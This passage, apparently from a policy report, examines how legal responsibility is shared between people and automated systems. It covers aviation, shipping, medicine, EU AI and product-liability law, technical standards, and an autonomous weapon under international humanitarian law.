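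The person makes every decision at Levels 1A and 1B. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions, but the person must be able to oversee and override it at any time. In cooperation, the system helps the person reach their own goal, and designers divide the tasks in advance. The system has to report what it is doing, but it and the person don't need a common picture of the situation. In collaboration, the person and the system pursue a shared goal, maintain shared awareness of the situation and can reassign tasks as the flight develops. That makes communication essential, and EASA suggests that a virtual co-pilot might talk with the pilot in ordinary language. EASA also notes that "shared awareness" is shorthand, because software has only a representation of the situation.

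EASA illustrates collaboration with a descent in which the AI controls the aircraft's speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. A task can pass from one to the other during the flight, but only one of them may hold it at a time. The designers also fix the full set of tasks the AI can take on, so a system approved to manage altitude can't start handling the radio when the pilot is busy. These limits should make it easier to establish afterwards who was supposed to be controlling the speed.

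The company seeking approval should first identify everyone who will use the system, their responsibilities, and the training and skills the design depends on. It should then describe how people and software divide the tasks in realistic scenarios, including some in which the AI performs badly, and involve representative users in design and testing. The regulator can then reject an unrealistic role before anyone has to perform it. If the system fits more than one level, the highest applies.

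EASA says much less about accountability at Level 2. It states that the end user "consistently remains accountable for the operations" and considers the existing arrangements unaffected. That is reasonable for cooperation, in which the pilot keeps full authority. In collaboration, however, the pilot remains fully accountable with only partial authority. A pilot who left the throttles alone during the descent, as the division of tasks requires, could still be held accountable for a stall that the AI caused by flying too slowly.

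Captains already answer for a flight even while the first officer is flying. But a first officer has their own licence and legal duties, so they can share responsibility for what happens in the cockpit in a way that a virtual co-pilot can't. Airliners still need two pilots, but if software eventually replaces one of them and the accountability rules stay the same, the remaining pilot will be more likely to become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

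The 2024 paper deferred Level 3 and noted that transferring authority to the machine would need specific thought about accountability. The port operator with eight tractors had roughly a Level 3A job, because she relied on an alert to know when to step in. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the paper that extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the human is remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August.

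*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned online essay about the draft's opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. With delegated oversight, an independent system monitors it instead of a person. The essay is a weak source for the details, but if its account is right, delegated oversight would leave no end user to hold accountable. Responsibility would then have to go to a company or to someone who made a decision before the flight.

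In September 2026, EASA still left open the question of who is responsible. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions that regulators could ask applicants, including who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation and whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The agency warned that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

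EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

EASA also initially excluded machine learning from components in the two highest categories of safety criticality, and its 2024 guidance covered only models that the developer freezes before approval. Freezing the model avoids the hardest version of Matthias's responsibility gap, because the model doesn't keep learning in use.

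The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats AI as a tool and avoids the language of teams. It advises against describing AI as though it were a person because doing so could confuse people about who is accountable. The FAA plans to introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and to deal separately with systems that continue to learn in service. The roadmap is a plan for developing safety methods and does not change the regulation under which the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation.

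The FAA's wording discourages the idea that a software teammate can share the blame. EASA's approach is more useful to designers, who must decide which tasks the software will perform and how the pilot will know this. The two are compatible, and it would be sensible to call the machine a tool while specifying the division of work as carefully as EASA does.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a much larger change for some drones. The proposed rules for flights beyond the operator's line of sight would largely shift responsibility from an individual pilot to the operating company. An operations supervisor would have final authority over the company's flights, and flight coordinators would monitor them and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. This is closer to Britain's system for vehicles with no user-in-charge than to the rules for an airline captain.

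### A ship's master ashore

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code covers cargo ships on which software or people ashore perform functions the crew would otherwise perform. It applies where the flag state, the country in which the ship is registered, considers the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service.

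The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it isn't mandatory, and nearly all of its provisions use the word "should". A flag state can make them binding by writing them into national law or into the conditions of a ship's approval.

In an earlier review of its treaties, IMO had identified the meaning of "master" and the status of remote operators as major unresolved issues. The new code keeps the master and changes where that person may work:

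- A human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, however autonomous the ship is.
- The master may be at a remote operations centre if nobody is aboard. If there are any crew or other people aboard, the master should be there too.
- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible for the ship at any moment.
- A master who takes over at a centre should have enough time and information to understand the situation before assuming responsibility.

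The code also gives the master the means to exercise that responsibility. The navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. The master should receive alerts at all times and be able to intervene when necessary, and the company's safety management system should preserve the master's overriding authority. It should be possible to control the ship from only one place at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore should show which place has control. A company that prevented its master from slowing down in fog would find it hard to argue later that the decision was entirely the master's.

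Some of the code's expectations are very demanding. The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should always be "able and prepared" to take over from its autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. The code also requires that they have "ample time" and sufficient information to do so, but it doesn't define ample time. On the open ocean, a remote operator may have many minutes to understand a problem. In a narrow channel, they might have no more than the ten seconds in the UN rule for cars, and a large ship takes far longer to stop than a car.

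A ship that can no longer operate within its approved limits should enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and tested, such as stopping or holding position. The flag state has to be satisfied that the fallback is safe, so the design doesn't depend entirely on the master reacting in time.

The code allows each ship only one master at a time, but its manning provisions do not limit a master to one ship. Other provisions deal with centres that look after several ships. Workstations that show alerts for more than one ship should sort the alerts by ship, and an operator should be able to pass the alerts for some ships to another workstation. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. Manning levels should also take account of fatigue, emergencies and system failures.

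These provisions leave the number of ships per master to case-by-case approval. This is defensible because four ships at anchor could be easier to supervise than one in the Dover Strait, but it makes the emergency plan very important. One master ashore might be responsible for two uncrewed ships when a fire starts on the first and the second loses its steering near the coast. Remote operators could take control of both ships, but the master would remain responsible for them. Another master could take over the second ship, but would first need time to understand the situation, and there might not be enough.

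Clear rules on delegation would help, but IMO's members concluded that separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and duties were unnecessary "at this stage", according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code calls for clear lines of authority among remote operators and crew, but leaves each company and flag state to work out what a master may delegate and whether a master who delegates properly is still responsible for the other person's mistakes.

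Governments also disagreed about remote control centres. The code expects remote operators to have qualifications at least equal to those in the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote work. It allows a flag state to treat a control centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the usual watchkeeping rules can apply there. One delegation argued that nobody yet had enough experience of these centres to decide whether that made sense.

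IMO plans to gather this experience before it adopts a mandatory code, which the committee wants to do in 2030, for entry into force in 2032. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. In May, the committee ran out of time to design the experience-building phase and left that work for its December 2026 session. Individual countries will probably keep making their own decisions about the remote master for several years, even for ships that trade internationally.

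Britain already has firmer rules for some small vessels. The third edition of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, covers workboats less than 24 metres long, and regulations give it legal force. It includes an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels. Maritime UK, an industry body, also publishes a voluntary code of practice on the design and operation of autonomous vessels and the competence of the people who run them.

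British law may not need a new kind of master for autonomous vessels. The Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines "master" to include every person who has command or charge of a ship, except a pilot (the local expert who guides ships through difficult waters). The definition does not require the master to be aboard, so someone in a control room could satisfy it. It is less helpful when a supervisor, a remote operator and a contractor's technician each control part of what the vessel does, so companies need to settle who has command before it leaves port.

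### Clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers

Medicine has no single regulator for the whole human-machine team. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Britain regulate medical devices, including some software, but neither generally tells doctors how to treat patients. The EU's Medical Device Regulation leaves the delivery of medical care to national law. Professional standards and negligence law therefore still hold clinicians responsible for their decisions, while the device rules mainly bind the manufacturer.

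This makes it important to know which software the device rules cover. Under a 2016 amendment to American law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
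- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is the most relevant to responsibility. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA explains what a clinician needs for an independent review, including the software's purpose, the patient information it used, and a plain account of its logic, supporting evidence and limitations. A program that compares a patient's blood pressure with a published guideline and lists suitable drugs, with reasons, could meet all four conditions. A program that looks for bleeding on a brain scan would fail because it analyses an image. The FDA also treats an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device, because the clinician may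 not have time to review the reasons before acting.

The test is sensible in principle, because people who can check advice have more control over the result than people who can't. It also means that the FDA relies most heavily on clinicians for the software it doesn't review. The test depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to enable, which may differ from what happens in a busy clinic, where a doctor might have all the reasons on the screen but only 30 seconds to read them. The doctor would probably still have to justify the prescription, and the software's recommendation would be a poor justification.

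The EU regulation gives less weight to the possibility of review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into Class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by an independent body. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A manufacturer could not exempt the blood-pressure program from the regulation simply by showing the doctor the reasons for its recommendations. The assessment checks the software without relying on the doctor's attention, but it costs the manufacturer more and probably causes some delay for patients.

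Great Britain's rules derive from older EU directives, which put much decision-support software in the lowest class and allowed manufacturers to declare their own compliance. The MHRA has proposed stricter classification. Under any of these systems, the manufacturer must define the intended use, support its claims with evidence, give adequate instructions and, once the device is on sale, investigate and report serious incidents.

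EU manufacturers must also reduce risks as far as possible through safe design, then through protective measures, and only then through warnings and training. If testing showed that a program often missed fractures in children, a warning in the manual would not be enough when the company could reasonably fix the software or stop it from accepting children's scans. This helps protect against liability sinks by limiting how much of a known problem a manufacturer can pass to the clinician.

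Hospitals have duties too. An American hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about any death that a device may have caused or contributed to. It must normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors can report problems to the FDA but generally have no federal duty to do so. In the EU, a hospital that changes the intended purpose of a device can take on the manufacturer's obligations, for example if it diagnoses children with software approved for adults. A hospital that makes software for its own use must meet separate conditions, including justifying why no equivalent product on the market would be suitable.

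England's National Health Service divides the work more explicitly through two clinical safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each party must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer and produce its own safety case. A manufacturer can test whether its software reads an X-ray correctly, but it can't easily know that one hospital sends urgent results to an inbox that nobody checks at night. The hospital can find this out, and it must look for such problems when it prepares its safety case.

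Individual clinicians' responsibility has changed least. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make when they use AI. That is reasonable if a doctor ignores an obvious error, but it gives little guidance on how much a doctor should check software that is nearly always right. The National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, has asked for evidence on how manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians should share responsibility.

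Some devices make decisions that the clinician doesn't check. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without an eye specialist's interpretation. In the study behind the authorisation, it correctly identified 87% of patients with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. Staff in an ordinary doctor's surgery can use it even if they can't read the photographs themselves.

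It would be strange to blame a family doctor for failing to correct a result when the FDA authorised the device for use without a specialist's review. The American Medical Association has argued that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for harm caused directly by system failure or misdiagnosis, and carry insurance for it. The maker of IDx-DR agreed to do this for its product. The doctor would still be responsible for using the device on a suitable patient and for arranging treatment after a positive result. However, the FDA's authorisation didn't move liability to the company, so a patient might have a harder case if the doctor used a product whose manufacturer hadn't accepted liability.

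### Who has the final say

Regulators can control the training and working conditions of pilots, ships' masters and clinicians, so keeping them responsible is easier to justify than holding a commuter responsible while they read in a self-driving car. But even a licensed professional can watch only a limited number of machines, and can't stop an action a machine has already taken. The rules are clearest when the professional has time to overrule the machine.

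| Question | Aviation | Shipping | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has final authority? | The pilot in command; the FAA has proposed a company's operations supervisor for some drones | The master | Usually the treating clinician |
| Can that person be remote? | Yes for drones, but airliners need pilots aboard | Yes, if nobody is aboard | Often, subject to local rules on care and licensing |
| Can one person oversee several machines? | EASA's Level 3A includes a person supervising a fleet of drones | The IMO code sets no fixed limit, but the flag state must approve the arrangement | Device rules set no general limit |
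| Does responsibility move when the machine has authority? | Not at EASA's Level 2; unsettled at Level 3 | No, the master remains responsible | Not automatically, though a manufacturer may accept liability |

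## What do general AI laws, product liability and technical standards add?

Most workplaces where people and machines share the work, such as warehouses with robots, have no equivalent of a ship's master, an airline captain or a treating doctor, so responsibility there depends mainly on rules that apply across industries. These rules mostly bind companies. The European Union has a particularly detailed set, and the parts most relevant here take effect between December 2026 and August 2028.

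### Providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides most of its duties between two parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The Act excludes purely military and national security uses. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, or because it is part of a regulated product and affects safety.

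The list includes ranking emergency calls. Suppose an ambulance service buys software that ranks calls by urgency, and a dispatcher uses the ranking to decide where to send the next ambulance. The software company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer. Before selling the software, the company must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, document it, write instructions and show that it complies with the Act.

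The company must also design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 14, in the amended text on the European Commission's website, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving strangely;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
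- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the ambulance service to carry out, or both. Under Article 26, the ambulance service, as deployer, must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A dispatcher lacks authority if her manager disciplines her for overriding the ranking, and she may lack support if she has 30 calls waiting. The service must also tell staff before it introduces the software, monitor it, and keep its logs. If the service has reason to think the software may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the software and inform the provider and the authorities.

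These duties belong to the ambulance service. The Act gives the dispatcher no duties of her own, so it is less likely to make her a moral crumple zone than a rule naming her as the responsible person would be, but it doesn't protect her from discipline or a negligence claim.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, even though the bias appears in the deployer's workplace. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because often nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both provider and deployer accountable. This would help, but an authority could already act against an ambulance service that overloads its dispatchers, because deployers have a duty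 to provide competent and properly supported overseers.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for inspectors, who can't easily tell with traditional methods whether oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly check that a stop button works, but finding out whether dispatchers remain aware of their own over-reliance would take something closer to a psychology experiment.

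### How a user becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer can take on the provider's duties in three situations, sometimes without realising it. The ambulance service could put its own name on the software, although a contract may then allocate the duties differently. It could make a substantial modification, for example by retraining the software on its own calls in a way that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance. Or it could start using an AI system that wasn't high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, to rank emergency calls.

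The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out these duties and added fines for breaching them. But a company doesn't have to cooperate under this rule if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The chatbot's maker could therefore avoid these duties to the ambulance service by adding a sentence to its terms. This is fair to a company that never wanted its product in a control room, but it leaves the ambulance service with a provider's duties and perhaps too little information to fulfil them.

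Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies an AI model or component for it. The supplier can refuse to sign, so a careful buyer has a reason to settle these questions before using the chatbot.

It isn't always clear when a modification becomes substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that AI systems change frequently. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines covering modifications and responsibilities along the supply chain.

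### Later dates and a narrower reach

The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated), only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission recognises in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements.

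| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The revised Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market from that day |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices, and, at the latest, new AI requirements for machinery |

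The high-risk rules do not apply to systems on the market before the relevant date, or to later copies of the same model, unless their design changes significantly. But if the ambulance service is a public authority, it and its supplier must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act also covers fewer human-machine teams than its general language suggests. Annex I lists, in two sections, the product laws that can make AI high-risk. Section A includes medical devices, and AI in those products must meet the Act's own requirements. Section B includes cars, aircraft and marine equipment. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a Section B product, Articles 14, 25 and 26 don't apply directly, and each sector's own rules must incorporate the design requirements. The Act therefore adds more to medicine than to roads, aviation or shipping. From August 2028, a hospital that uses high-risk software to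 read scans will have to give the radiologist who oversees it adequate training, authority and support, a duty that European device law has not stated as explicitly.

### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 that predates modern machine learning. It mainly covers what manufacturers must do before they sell a machine. An independent body will have to assess safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour.

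The regulation treats the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine as a distinct role, and some of its requirements would have helped the operator at the container port. Where supervision is relevant, the machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its movements, warn her of present or impending danger, and let her stop it remotely. It must not run when the supervisory function is off. It must also either work inside an enclosed zone or be able to detect people and obstacles. Machines with some autonomy should communicate to people nearby what they are about to do and why. The regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person can supervise, so an EU port could still give one person eight tractors if its risk assessment supported it.

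The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the AI Act's rules on design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online explanation of the amendments, describes the protection as moved, not dropped. This is accurate for the manufacturer's duties, including design for human oversight. But the Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, so the new requirements may omit a deployer's duty to assign competent overseers.

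A warehouse owner still has duties under EU workplace safety law, which requires suitable equipment and adequate training for the workers who use it. Those duties are older and more general, and don't mention an overseer's authority to override a machine. The full AI Act may also apply if a separate AI system allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour, because Annex III lists that use. The owner could then have stricter duties for the software that allocates tasks than for the software that drives a one-tonne truck near the workers.

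### A claim by an injured worker

None of these safety rules directly compensates an injured person. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, gives people a right to compensation for harm from defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put it into effect through national law.

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse near Antwerp buys an autonomous pallet truck in March 2027. A Japanese company made the truck, an Antwerp firm imported it, and a small Danish company wrote the software that detects people. In June the manufacturer installs an update over the internet. A week later a packer reaches into an aisle for a box and the truck, which should stop for people, crushes her foot. The truck had alerted the shift supervisor, but he had muted its alerts.

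The packer first needs a product that the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers. The truck qualifies because it reached the market after 8 December 2026. Its software is also a product in its own right, even if it runs in the cloud. Under the directive's recitals, the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage. She can claim for her foot injury, including medical costs and lost wages, and for any medically recognised psychological harm. Whether she can also claim for pain depends on national law. If the truck crushed her own phone, she can claim for that too, unless she used it only for work. The warehouse can't use the directive to claim for its damaged stock.

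She then has to choose whom to sue. The directive sets out the liable parties in order:

| Party | When it is liable | In the packer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | Whenever the product was defective and caused the damage | The Japanese company |
| Manufacturer of a component | When its component made the product defective and the main manufacturer supplied it or agreed to its use | The Danish company, if its software was at fault |
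| Importer and authorised representative | When the manufacturer is outside the EU | The Antwerp firm |
| Fulfilment company, which stores and ships goods for others | When the EU has no importer or authorised representative | Nobody, because there is an importer |
| Distributor | When the victim can't identify any of the above in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month | The dealer, only if it fails to answer |
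| Online platform | On the same condition, for some consumer sales | Nobody |

The first three parties in her case can each be liable for the full amount, so she could sue only the Antwerp importer, which could then seek to recover money from the others. This largely solves the problem of many hands for the victim. Her employer isn't on the list because it only used the truck. It would count as a manufacturer if it had built the truck for its own use, or had substantially modified it without the original manufacturer's consent and then put it back into service.

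Once the packer has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the importer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the importer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the raw evidence is several million lines of sensor data. The directive's disclosure duty applies only to the parties to the case, so if her employer has the only record of the muted alerts, she may have to rely on national procedure to get it.

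The packer still has to prove that the truck was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must presume a defect if any of the following applies:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm;
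- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If a truck that should stop for people drives into a woman in a well-lit aisle, that looks like an obvious malfunction. Her lawyer could also argue that the truck did not comply with the Machinery Regulation's rules on detecting people. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect, and a crushed foot is typical when a truck fails to detect people.

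If those presumptions don't apply, the court must still presume the defect, causation or both when proving them would be excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity, and she shows that they are likely. The importer can rebut any of these presumptions. The word "likely" will probably cause a lot of litigation, because courts in different countries may require different amounts of evidence to satisfy it.

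The importer might reply that the truck was safe in March and became defective only in June. A defendant can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or an update within the manufacturer's control. The importer could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This would be difficult, because engineers have known for decades that trucks must detect people in aisles.

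This rule also limits the responsibility gap that Matthias described for machines that learn. The court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and a recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The packer can receive compensation even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error.

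The importer owes the victim the same amount even though the supervisor muted the alerts. Where a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage, the victim can recover the full amount, though national law may let the importer claim a contribution from the third party. This makes it less useful to blame the nearest worker. The result could be different if the truck had crushed the supervisor's foot, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault. Overseers in human-machine teams are often close enough to the machine to be injured, and a manufacturer then has a strong incentive to argue that they weren't paying attention.

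The packer has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and a liable party. She normally loses the right to sue ten years after the truck reached the market. Workplace accident insurance will probably pay some of her losses first, and the insurer may take over that part of her claim.

The lorry driver at the British port couldn't use any of this. Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old directive and leaves it unclear whether software alone is a product. He could bring a claim over the tractor as a whole, but without the new presumptions.

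### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to deal with fault-based claims. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

That directive would have helped the packer sue her employer, where national law allows such a claim. She would have had to show that the warehouse breached a duty of care, for example by ignoring the instructions on alerts. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the truck did, and the truck's behaviour injured her, the court would have presumed that the breach caused that behaviour, though the warehouse could have rebutted this presumption. Courts could also have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence.

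A recital in the proposal excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person then decided what to do, on the grounds that such harm is no harder to trace than harm from any other human mistake. The proposal would probably not have covered the ambulance dispatcher's case. Still, its withdrawal leaves protection uneven, because victims across the EU get similar help with claims against manufacturers, while claims against the companies that choose how to use the machines depend on 27 national laws.

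### What the standards ask for

Several international standards deal with roles and explanations, and companies often cite them as evidence of good practice. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a standard on AI terminology, distinguishes roles such as the producer who develops a system, the provider who offers a product or service based on it, the customer, the user, and the people whom the system affects. It doesn't require anyone to fill these roles. Its definition of "provider" differs slightly from the AI Act's, so a contract that uses the word should specify which meaning applies.

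ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify that it meets them. Senior managers must assign and communicate responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles. The standard's list of controls includes a way for staff to report concerns and an allocation of responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. A company can omit a control if it justifies doing so. If the warehouse had followed the standard, somebody would have been in charge of deciding whether supervisors could mute alerts. But the standard leaves the choice of whether to allow muting to the company, and a certificate isn't evidence that any particular truck is safe.

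IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard from the engineering body IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, Level 1 requires documentation with examples of how the system will behave, and Level 2 adds interactive training. At Level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At Level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation, and at Level 5 it explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanations to their needs. The standard doesn't set the level a pallet truck must reach, but a buyer can write a specific level into a contract, which is more useful than a promise that the truck is "transparent".

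### How much weight does a voluntary standard have?

A harmonised standard is optional, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show compliance in another way. ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't carry the AI Act's presumption of compliance. Military safety standards such as America's MIL-STD-882E and Britain's Def Stan 00-056 mostly bind suppliers through contracts.

In *Ward v The Ritz Hotel* (1992), a man fell over a balcony balustrade that was much lower than a British Standard recommended. The standard wasn't legally binding, but the Court of Appeal treated it as strong evidence of sensible precautions and found the hotel negligent. A company can meet a standard and still be negligent if it knew of a danger that the standard didn't address.

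A standard's relevance in court depends heavily on how closely it matches the accident. For the packer's injury, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks and how they detect people, would be much more relevant than certification to an AI management standard. Breaching either standard wouldn't by itself trigger the directive's presumption of a defect, which requires a breach of a mandatory rule.

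### The American approach

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk rules or of the Product Liability Directive. Most claims for harm instead fall under state tort law, the law of civil wrongs, as negligence or product liability. An injured warehouse worker normally receives workers' compensation from the employer's insurer without proving fault, and in exchange usually can't sue the employer. To seek further compensation, she would sue the manufacturer.

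In many US states she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which can require expensive experts. Software inside a truck is clearly part of a product, but courts have disagreed about software on its own. American claimants usually have broad rights to demand documents before trial, so they have less need for a disclosure rule like Europe's new one. But some states let a jury reduce the manufacturer's share by assigning part of the fault to an employer whom the worker can't sue. The muted alerts could therefore reduce an American packer's compensation, while a European packer would still receive the full amount.

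American courts also decide for themselves whether an industry's usual practice is good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs didn't carry radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable. A manufacturer whose truck matched every competitor's could be held liable for the same reason, and it might not learn what the law required until after somebody was hurt.

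## Who is responsible under international law for an autonomous weapon?

In war, the main rules for autonomous weapons come from international humanitarian law, a body of treaties and custom that protects civilians and limits how armed forces may fight. It applies to every weapon, including those invented after governments agreed the rules. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to an army's autonomous drone. When an attack violates humanitarian law, the state that carried it out may be responsible to other states, the person who launched it may be guilty of a war crime, and a commander may be guilty of failing to prevent or punish that crime.

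In a hypothetical case, an army captain sends an autonomous drone to destroy enemy supply lorries along 20 kilometres of road. The drone will search for six hours and attack any vehicle whose shape and heat match those of a military lorry. The captain has read a test report warning that the drone often mistakes civilian lorries of the same make for military ones. That morning a relief agency had told brigade headquarters that it would be evacuating villagers along the road, but the captain didn't check the messages before the launch. The drone hits a lorry full of evacuees and kills 11 of them. The captain's commander, a colonel, had approved the mission.

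When the captain launched the drone, she didn't know which lorry it would hit, or where or when. This uncertainty is normal with autonomous weapons, which attack whatever matches a general profile, and it complicates all three kinds of responsibility.

### The state that used the drone

A state is responsible for a wrongful act if somebody's conduct breached one of its international obligations and the law attributes that conduct to the state. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) treats this as the baseline form of responsibility for violations of humanitarian law.

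The attack is easy to attribute to the state, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do in a war, even when soldiers disobey orders. The captain who launched the drone is an agent of the state, so the drone doesn't need to be one. If a militia had launched a drone that the state had supplied, a court would have to decide how far the state directed or controlled the attack.

Identifying the breach takes more work, because several rules might apply.

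| Rule | What it requires | How it applies to the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Forces must not make civilians the object of an attack | Disputed: the captain was aiming at military lorries, and some lawyers think the rule covers only deliberate attacks on civilians |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Forces must not use a weapon that they can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they can't limit | Arguable: the drone often confuses the two kinds of lorry, but no treaty sets an acceptable error rate |
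| Proportionality | Forces must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage | Weak: the rule concerns the harm expected beforehand, and the captain expected little or none |
| Precautions | Forces must do everything feasible to check that targets are military and to minimise civilian harm | Strong: the captain could have read the morning's messages in a few minutes |

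The state is therefore probably responsible for failing to take precautions, and nobody has to prove that the captain meant to kill civilians. The general law of state responsibility doesn't require intent or carelessness, but a particular obligation may, so lawyers disagree about whether a mistaken attack breaches the rule on distinction.

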